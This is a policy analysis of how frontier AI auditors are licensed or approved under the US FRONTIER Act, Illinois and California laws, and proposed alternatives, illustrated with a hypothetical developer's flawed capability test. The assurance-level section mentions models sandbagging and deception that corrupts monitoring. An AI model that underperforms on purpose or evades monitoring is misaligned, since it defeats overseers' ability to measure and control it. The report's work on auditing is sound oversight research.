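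Capability tests cannot settle this disagreement because they measure only part of p. For small risks, p is roughly the number of people who would try such an attack multiplied by the extra chance of success that the model gives each of them. If 20 people would try and the model raises each one's chance by 0.05 percentage points, p is 1 per cent. A good test could improve the estimate of that extra chance, but not the estimate of how many people would try, which an intelligence agency might know more about than any laboratory.

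The benefits are just as hard to determine. The bill does not specify whether to count a developer's profits, the value to its customers or gains in national security. It also does not specify whether to count only the benefits beyond those that existing models already provide. If Tarn's customers could get nearly the same service from a competitor, the added benefit might be $100 million instead of $2 billion, and the highest acceptable probability would fall from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

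The test also allows more risk when a model is more useful. If the benefits were $20 billion, Tarn could release a model with a 9 per cent chance of causing 20,000 deaths. Few people would call that risk acceptable, but the definition sets no upper limit.

A model can even pass without a cheap and effective safeguard. Suppose a $10 million filter would cut the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, reducing the expected loss by $200 million. The filter would clearly be worth buying, but the model passes without it because $2 billion exceeds the expected loss of $0.4 billion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare each safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents, which is a better way to decide how much safety to require.

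Assessors could still recognise extreme cases, such as a highly capable model with no safeguards against weapons work. Their conclusions about less extreme cases would be judgements rather than measurements. The Under Secretary could make these judgements more consistent by specifying, in the minimum requirements for assessments, which benefits count, how to value lives, and which probabilities need an explanation. A numerical limit on risk would help more, but the bill does not require one.

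### What the June draft did differently

The bill developed from Title I of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a favourable 2026 commentary, calls the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
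| Developers that need an IVO | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending in 36 months |
| Compliance check | By the same IVO | By an unlicensed third party |
| Reports on adequacy | Twice a year | At least every six months |
| Deadline for hiring an IVO | One year after enactment | Normally one year after the first IVO with capacity gets a licence |
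| Revocation when verified models fail | No exception | Exception if the developer ignored adequate advice |
| Duration | Three years | No expiry date |

Under the draft, more developers would have needed an outside judgement on adequacy. A developer earning $600 million a year would have needed an IVO under the draft but would not under the bill. Tarn, with $400 million in three years, would not have needed one under either text. The draft also required an IVO to assess adequacy separately for each category of catastrophic risk. The bill does not, so a report could give a reassuring overall verdict but contain little about biological weapons.

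CAISI already drafts methods for testing AI, and its technical knowledge would help it choose good assessors. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and allowed it to charge fees. The bill authorises no specific sum for licensing, and a new office with little money could struggle to judge applicants' methods.

Licensing could have conflicted with CAISI's other work, though. The centre relies partly on information that developers provide voluntarily, and the draft barred governments from regulating companies using information those companies had given the centre. A broad reading of that ban could have stopped officials from acting on the audit reports. The bill avoids the problem by making a regulator responsible for licensing.

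The three-year limit would have forced Congress to review the scheme. But assessments could have started as late as a year after enactment, so a developer might have received only four or five reports before the law expired. Firms would have had little reason to build an assessment business for such a short period.

The liability shield is almost the same in both texts. The draft's version is adapted from a law that protects makers and distributors of emergency medical products, and still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim. The bill removes that passage but keeps the medical products law's definition of wilful misconduct.

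One group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have blocked states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The bill would only block states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, incident reporting and outside audits of catastrophic risk, but it would do so without a time limit.

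Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, she praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but still wanted changes. Her praise for the auditing provisions is fair on access and reporting, but fewer developers would have to use a licensed assessor under the bill than under the draft.

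### The position in December 2026

The bill appears to have still been in committee in early December 2026. The House had referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in September. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee session that month to amend and vote on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

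Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could change any part of it.

In September, OpenAI backed parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal requirement that a third party assess developers' work. OpenAI's support makes the audits more politically plausible, but the company did not endorse the whole bill, and it would also benefit from the bill's limit on new state requirements.

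In June the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would not create a licensing system, but a permanent CAISI could develop test methods for licensed assessors to use, whichever office issued the licences.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security on 1 June, and that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the next day. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs a law from Congress to make private companies hire licensed assessors. The FRONTIER Act would also restrict the president's powers by making its emergency procedure the only way for the executive branch to limit a frontier model on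 the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

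## What do US states require of AI auditors?

Illinois and California have enacted laws on AI auditors, though Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Illinois requires the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor but lets them choose which one. California will register auditors and designate some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

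### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and safety rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act.

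The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Tarn, with $400 million in revenue in three years, would be exempt.

Large developers must file disclosure statements with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027. They must also have a safety framework and an audit from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that grows past the limit after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. If Tarn earned $600 million in 2028, it would count as large from 1 January 2029 and would need an auditor from 1 April. The Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor's report.

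The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. Under that section, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly, publish a report with each new model, and summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

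Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act entitles state officials only to the redacted version, so they would need the developer's cooperation or some other legal power to see the redacted passages.

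The Act sets much the same conditions for auditors as the federal bill does for its compliance audits: competence in frontier-model safety, no financial interest on either side, and a fee that does not depend on the result. No official verifies in advance that an auditor meets these conditions. Illinois will publish a list of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but the Act does not provide for a list of auditors.

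The Act's penalties also apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a careless report faces none. A developer that has no proper audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The developer might be able to sue the auditor for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain about a report that is too favourable.

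### Would the Illinois audit catch Tarn's mistake?

It probably would not, for the same reason as the compliance audit in the federal bill. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses capability thresholds, but the developer chooses the tests and the cut-off, and Tarn followed its own framework.

Section 10 also forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The audit covers the whole section, so if the law is read literally, the auditor might have to consider whether Tarn misled the public by announcing that its model was below the threshold.

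Tarn would have a defence, because the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. But to decide whether Tarn's statement was reasonable, the auditor would have to ask whether one prompt and no search tool were enough to support it, which is very close to asking whether the decision was valid. The exemption would be much harder to use if Tarn repeated the claim after learning of the 61 per cent result. A less ambitious auditor could simply ask managers whether they believed the statement, because the Act sets no minimum amount of work.

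The law firm Cooley expects auditors to evaluate judgements about model safety and verify that safeguards work. An auditor could do both, but this goes beyond what the Act requires, which is a finding on compliance and an assessment of internal controls. Separately, the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act sets no qualifications for those evaluators.

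### How California's SB 813 changed

Under Senator Jerry McNerney's original March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

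The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, strongly criticised this defence. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the company or the software's developer. The committee also warned that MROs competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. The organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become an MRO and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify.

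Consumer lawyers argued that a developer could already defend itself in court by showing that it had followed good standards, so the new defence would matter most when an MRO's standards were bad. This objection is convincing because a developer with sound evidence of its care would lose little by having to present it. Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that government agencies could not keep up with AI and that independent experts could set standards faster. Their point supports using private assessors, but it does not show that a certificate should defeat a negligence claim.

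McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that version. By January 2026 the bill had a new structure, and the summary of its provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) does not include the presumption.

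| Version | Who would designate the assessor | Effect of its work in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None listed |
| July 2026, as amended | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Relevant but not conclusive |
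| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose an MRO had certified Tarn's model based on its 38 per cent score, and someone then used the model to injure people. Under the first version, the victims would have lost even if they showed that Tarn's testing was careless. Under the second, they could have used the 61 per cent result to challenge the presumption. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard alongside the other evidence.

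The commission was removed from the bill late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the July version, in which the commission would have written two levels of standard. Ordinary auditors would have checked whether an AI system met the legal minimum, and IVOs whether it substantially exceeded that minimum, using criteria that included whether its risk was appropriate given its foreseeable misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission could not have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

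Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which has no commission and no two-level standard. The Government Operations Agency must publish its requirements for IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risk, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over misleading reports, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

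The agency could use these requirements to address elicitation, for instance by rejecting an applicant that planned to test every model with one prompt. But the law does not give IVOs a right of access, require anyone to hire them, or specify what they must conclude about a model. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the bill's sponsor argues that IVOs should examine models with their own tools and not just audit paperwork. The final law allows this but does not require it.

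The law is also unclear about whether a laboratory that only does testing, such as Merrow, could become an IVO. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But another clause allows IVOs to register without doing compliance audits. The agency will need to settle this, since testing laboratories are the bodies most likely to notice weak elicitation.

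Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance. The report need not include findings on particular models, so the public may not learn of a bad result unless the IVO or the developer publishes it.

### Registration under AB 1405

As first written, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state from 2027. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Legislators revived it in 2026, replaced enrolment with registration and delayed the start to 2029. Governor Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 813.

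From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law.

Unregistered auditors may not do this work, so registration has the legal effect of a licence. But an auditor registers by paying a fee and filing information, and the law requires no examination or inspection. The auditor must list its accreditations, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Customers could use it to check whether an auditor has given good reasons to trust its methods.

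The fee might keep out small specialists. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split the lower estimate equally, each would pay $100,000 a year.

AB 1405 is stricter about how auditors work. They must follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and keep their evidence for ten years. They may not audit their own work. A person who held a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit cannot audit that former employer for 12 months. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while the audit is under way. An earlier version barred auditors from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

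The auditor's report must disclose material gaps in the evidence and in the access the auditor received. This is better than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which need not list what the client withheld. Where appropriate, the report must also describe how to fix each deficiency. Hollis would therefore have the same trouble combining this work with certification as under the federal bill.

Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. A removed auditor could no longer sell covered audits. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules count as meeting AB 1405's requirements on independence and reporting, and the state accountancy board investigates their violations. The board knows a lot about auditors' conduct, but it would need outside help to judge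 a test of a model's biology skills.

As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems. Legislators had dropped such requirements from several bills, including the state's 2025 frontier AI law, but two companion chatbot bills that would require audits were still pending. The registry could still affect large frontier developers, because the 2025 law requires them to follow a published safety framework. If one of them paid an outsider to check its compliance, the outsider would have to register from 2029. An auditor hired for the Illinois audit might also need to register if it reported on compliance with California law.

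| | Illinois Act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody; the developer chooses | Government Operations Agency designates it | Government Operations Agency registers it |
| On what evidence | None filed with the state | Qualifications, methods, metrics and independence | Accreditations, standards used and the basis for claims about its methods |
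| What the auditor attests | Whether the developer substantially complied with section 10 | Not specified; its expertise must be in assessing risk | The results of an audit of controls needed to comply with state law |
| Sanction on the auditor | None in the Act | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

### Other states and federal pre-emption

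*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, though Connecticut arguably acted first. According to Fathom, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026 in which independent experts check AI products against safety outcomes set by the state. Virginia had ordered a study of the IVO model in April, and Ohio has a bill that would introduce the model there. None of these measures requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Cities can add their own rules, as New York City did with bias audits of hiring software, but in Illinois only the state can regulate frontier models.

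States were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). An act of Congress is the more serious threat to these laws. The FRONTIER Act would limit what states can require of developers on outside audits of catastrophic risk, which the Illinois audit covers. Courts might have to decide how far that limit applies to the law Illinois has already passed. California's two laws look safer because they regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to survive November's midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

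Illinois also requires its emergency management agency to designate any federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will comply with Illinois law by following the federal rules, and breaking them would also violate the Illinois Act. A federal audit could therefore replace the Illinois one even if Congress did not preempt state laws. If Congress has passed nothing by 1 January 2028, the Illinois audit duty will take effect with no official check on who performs the audits.

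## What alternatives to a government licence have been proposed?

Besides a government licence like the one in the FRONTIER Act, proposals for trustworthy checks on AI developers include a board that inspects auditors, a profession that disciplines its own members, competing private regulators, and researchers who do not need anyone's approval. The private regulators would still need a licence, but they would have to show different things to hold it.

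### An oversight board for auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. They modelled it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies and was created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, and it could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would have final approval of its standards. It would be a private non-profit so that it could pay staff more than a government agency and change its rules faster.

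The board could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. NABCB's assessors watch certifiers at work but do not redo the audit. If one auditor accepted Tarn's score of 38 per cent and a second team got 61 per cent, the board would have reason to question the first auditor's work.

Accreditation would have tiers. Individuals would first show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in subjects such as capability evaluation or biosecurity. ISO/IEC 42006 does not require Hollis's auditors to specialise in this way. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, and academics could train as auditors to increase the number available.

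Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that AI companies should have outside audits rather than check their own work, whether AI proves to be an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the funders of AVERI, which he founded, include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI models. Some of the proposal's supporters could therefore gain from a bigger audit market.

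The main objection is that auditors under such a board could learn merely to satisfy whatever the inspectors measure, and that standards that take years to revise could fall behind models that change within months. Brundage and colleagues reply that the board should fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. That is sensible, but inspectors would need to be about as skilled as the auditors to judge whether their elicitation was good enough by current standards.

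The AI industry or the audit firms could also gain control of the board. The proposed safeguards are funding from varied sources, many board members from outside both industries, and power for several governments to appoint and remove members.

Independence from clients is harder to secure. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 per cent, and there are barely that many. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher for AI. They also want research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies being audited.

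A board with these powers would need new laws. Until then, its supporters are relying on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

### Which assurance level would cover a threshold decision?

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor has access to more information and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

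| Level | Typical access | Duration | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
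| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals; samples of test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Months at least | The auditor reproduced the developer's capability tests, and the developer followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several years | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
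| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all systems; inspections at short notice | Continuous | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. The proposal estimates that the top two levels could become achievable in early and late 2027, if large investments began soon.

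AAL-1 would not be enough to support a threshold decision. An auditor could honestly report finding no dangerous capability in three weeks, and Tarn could cite that report as support for its own result. The auditor might well catch Tarn's mistake, since adding a search tool takes little sophistication, but failing to find a mistake would prove little.

AAL-2 is the lowest level that could support a claim about a threshold decision. The auditors would have months, could remove the model's safeguards, and would go well beyond standard tests. They would also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. But the example conclusion in the table would not be enough, because an auditor who reproduced Tarn's test as written would get about 38 per cent again. The auditors would have to try their own elicitation and describe in their report how hard they tried.

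The two highest levels mostly add protection against dishonesty. Suppose Tarn has logs of 40 test runs and omits the run that scored 57 per cent from its decision record. An AAL-2 auditor who samples eight logs at random has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that run, while an AAL-3 auditor could see all 40. But even an honest developer and a fully informed auditor can both miss a technique that someone else discovers a month later.

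Audits that take months are also poorly suited to frequent releases. Separate AAL-2 audits of eight to ten models a year would cost at least $8 million to $10 million. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that each certificate state the model version and safety settings it covers, and that it be automatically flagged or downgraded after a material change.

### A profession of AI auditors

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, its term for checking and reporting whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government could support certification or registration of individual auditors, certification of particular processes such as bias audits, or accreditation of whole firms. It decided to start with individuals and judged the market too immature for the other two options.

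The government gave two main reasons for not relying on accreditation of assurance firms. Their services differ so much that general requirements for their skills and practices would be hard to write, and few standards exist yet for accredited firms to apply. The government suggested that the most feasible form of accreditation for now might be accredited certification of the firms' own management systems. Such a certificate would have the same weakness as Tarn's, because a well-organised firm can still run a poor test.

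Process certification seemed slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria for IT security, approval takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has deterred many firms. A certificate could also give the false impression that experts agree on a method, and make the method harder to update.

That last argument is a good one for capability tests, but it is also an argument against certifying people, because an examiner cannot fairly test whether candidates know how much elicitation is enough if experts have not settled the question. The UK government partly accepts this, since it says that creating a professional standard and a regulated industry body immediately may be premature. It wants a code of ethics and a skills framework first, and sees auditing as a possible starting point for certification.

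Supporters of a profession could reply that a professional body can police conduct even while methods are unsettled. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers, regular competence checks, peer review, and complaints and whistleblowing procedures. The body would publish disciplinary outcomes and could strike members off. An auditor who helped Tarn hide the 57 per cent run could then lose their professional standing as well as one client. Losing that standing would matter only if clients insisted on registered auditors.

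The disciplinary body would also need evidence. It could hardly judge a complaint about Tarn's auditor without seeing Tarn's confidential test records. Partnership on AI suggests that agreements with members could let overseers see client information.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, initially for one year, to begin this work. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding members, who include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. UK AISI, which tests frontier models, is not on the list.

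The consortium is writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and working out what information assessors need from developers. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says people would likely show that they follow the code by joining a professional register, but leaves the choice between certification and registration open. In September the trade association techUK reported in *One year on* (2026) that the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The National Physical Laboratory now leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, which could help settle the field's methods.

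### The first accredited certificates for individuals

Accredited personal certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 became available before the British profession was established. According to the 2025 roadmap, no existing certificate in AI assurance skills came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. On 18 August 2026, UKAS extended its accreditation of PECB, a company that certifies individuals, to cover PECB's certificates for lead auditors and lead implementers (PECB, 2026). A competitor, TRECCERT, announced in 2026 that ANAB had accredited it for the same two roles.

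TRECCERT calls its scheme the first of its kind to gain accreditation from any national accreditation body. PECB claims only to be the first accredited by UKAS, so both claims could be true.

Both companies are accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. According to TRECCERT, the standard requires an assessment based on a job analysis, a secure and reliable examination, and periodic recertification. TRECCERT's candidates take the examination online under remote supervision, at a standard price of €699.

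Neither company's announcement lists the examination topics, but the certificates are for people who audit or set up AI management systems, so the examinations should test how to apply ISO/IEC 42001. Neither announcement mentions testing a model or judging someone else's test. Even if an examination accurately measures what Hollis's lead auditor needs to know, it may not show whether that person would notice that Tarn's testers had stopped too early.

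### A market of competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license several private regulators and require AI companies to hire one of them. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. They first published the idea in 2019.

Their proposal responds to two problems. Governments often lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and the private standards bodies they rely on are not accountable to voters. A government would set the outcomes it wants, and private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving them. The regulators could impose requirements and, with government authorisation, collect fines. The FRONTIER Act draws on the same idea, but an IVO under the Act could only make recommendations.

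In Hadfield and Clark's example, which concerns biological weapons, developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company by a set date. An expert group would license companies whose work justifies high confidence that a model can withstand "state-of-the-art adversarial efforts" to get help with such weapons. The group would decide what this standard requires and update it as methods improve. Testing with one standard prompt and no search tool would fail the standard on any reasonable reading.

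The scheme works best when a government can measure the outcome. Suppose it allows self-driving cars two injury crashes per million miles, and the cars under one private regulator drive 50 million miles a year. If the regulator just met the limit, its cars would have about 100 injury crashes a year. If it allowed three per million miles, they would have about 150, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce.

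Biological attacks are too rare to show whether a private regulator or an IVO does its work well. The government could instead hire its own red team to attack models that a private regulator had passed, much as Hadfield and Clark suggest for facial recognition software in drones. If the red team then got a score of 61 per cent on Tarn's tasks, that would count directly against the regulator that had accepted a score of 38 per cent.

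### Would private regulators race to the bottom?

Under some proposals, developers would choose and pay their regulators, so a regulator could win business by being lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw.

Hadfield and Clark accept the risk. Their answer is that regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because any regulator that missed the government's outcomes would lose its licence. For this to work, several conditions have to hold:

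- The government measures results itself and has the money and technical staff to do so.
- Regulators believe that it will suspend or revoke licences.
- There are enough companies to support several regulators, and none of the regulators dominates.
- Companies can switch regulators easily.

Competitors would also have a reason to report a rival that cheated. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and American oversight of Boeing as cases where governments did not supervise private assessors properly.

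Frontier AI has barely enough developers to support competing private regulators. If five developers of equal size shared three regulators, two regulators might have two clients each and the third only one. Losing a client would cut the income of either of the first two by half and leave the third with none. A government might hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence, because doing so could force two developers to move to the remaining regulators at once. Hadfield and Clark say that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers. They hope that regulators could work in many countries, but this would not create more frontier developers.

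Defenders of the model include Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision, and Fathom, which emphasises that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate. This separation prevents a developer from judging its own system, but the developer would still pay the tester.

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk, which would give them a reason to look for weak elicitation. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer also can't lose more than its capital. One with $5 billion would lose no more in a $200 billion disaster than in a $5 billion one, so it has too little reason to worry about the worst cases.

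### Access for researchers without approval

Under each of these models, somebody decides who may act as a recognised auditor, and could shut out critics deliberately or through fees, insurance and staffing rules that only large firms can meet. An open-access model would instead give outside researchers legal protection and a way to test AI models without prior approval. It builds on *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which discusses how to design a system of third-party audits for AI.

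Researchers need the protection because a test for dangerous capabilities can look like misuse. To check whether a model will help with a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help. Developers' terms of service discourage such requests, and researchers may fear losing their accounts or facing legal action for making them or publishing the results.

In Tarn's case, open access might have exposed the mistake even if no approved auditor had looked for it. Any competent group could have given the released model a search tool and published a score of 61 per cent. Tarn could not have prevented this by choosing a friendlier auditor. But the group could have tested the model only after its release, when people who wanted to misuse it could use it too.

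Legal protection also does not give researchers the version of a model they most need, which is one with its safeguards removed. If the public version refuses to answer questions about weapons, a low score may reflect its safeguards and show little about what it could do without them. Anthropic's testers had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, but giving such a version to anyone who asked would be reckless, so somebody has to vet the people who test for the most dangerous capabilities. Secure facilities could reduce the danger by letting researchers run tests without taking a copy of the model, but early trials of one such system have used only small models that were not in commercial use.

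Brundage and colleagues later made a more cautious proposal. They support a "safe harbour", meaning protection from lawsuits and account suspensions, for researchers who test in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Researchers would not need permission in advance, because a court or other body could decide after a dispute arose whether they had met these conditions. Brundage and colleagues oppose blanket immunity and warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

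The conditions could still become a form of approval. The safe harbour would protect only those who follow established best practice, and the proposed oversight board could help define that practice. If the board wrote its rules for large audit firms, a university group with an unusual method might lose its protection. Rules about conduct, such as a requirement to give a developer time to fix a problem before publishing it, would carry less of this risk than rules about qualifications or methods.

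Even without a law, developers can publish permission for safety testing, name a contact for reports and promise not to retaliate, as many companies already do for researchers who find security flaws in software.

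## Do accredited and licensed auditors find what they should?

Other industries have used approved auditors for decades, with mixed results. These auditors have often missed serious problems or left them out of their reports, especially when the companies they audited chose and paid them. The best evidence comes from a trial in India, in which researchers checked the auditors' measurements against independent ones.

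### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules for auditors were strict on paper. The state pollution board recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for inaccurate reports. Each team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

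Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 factories, which they ran with the board. By random draw, 233 factories came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
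- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' earned more.

Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

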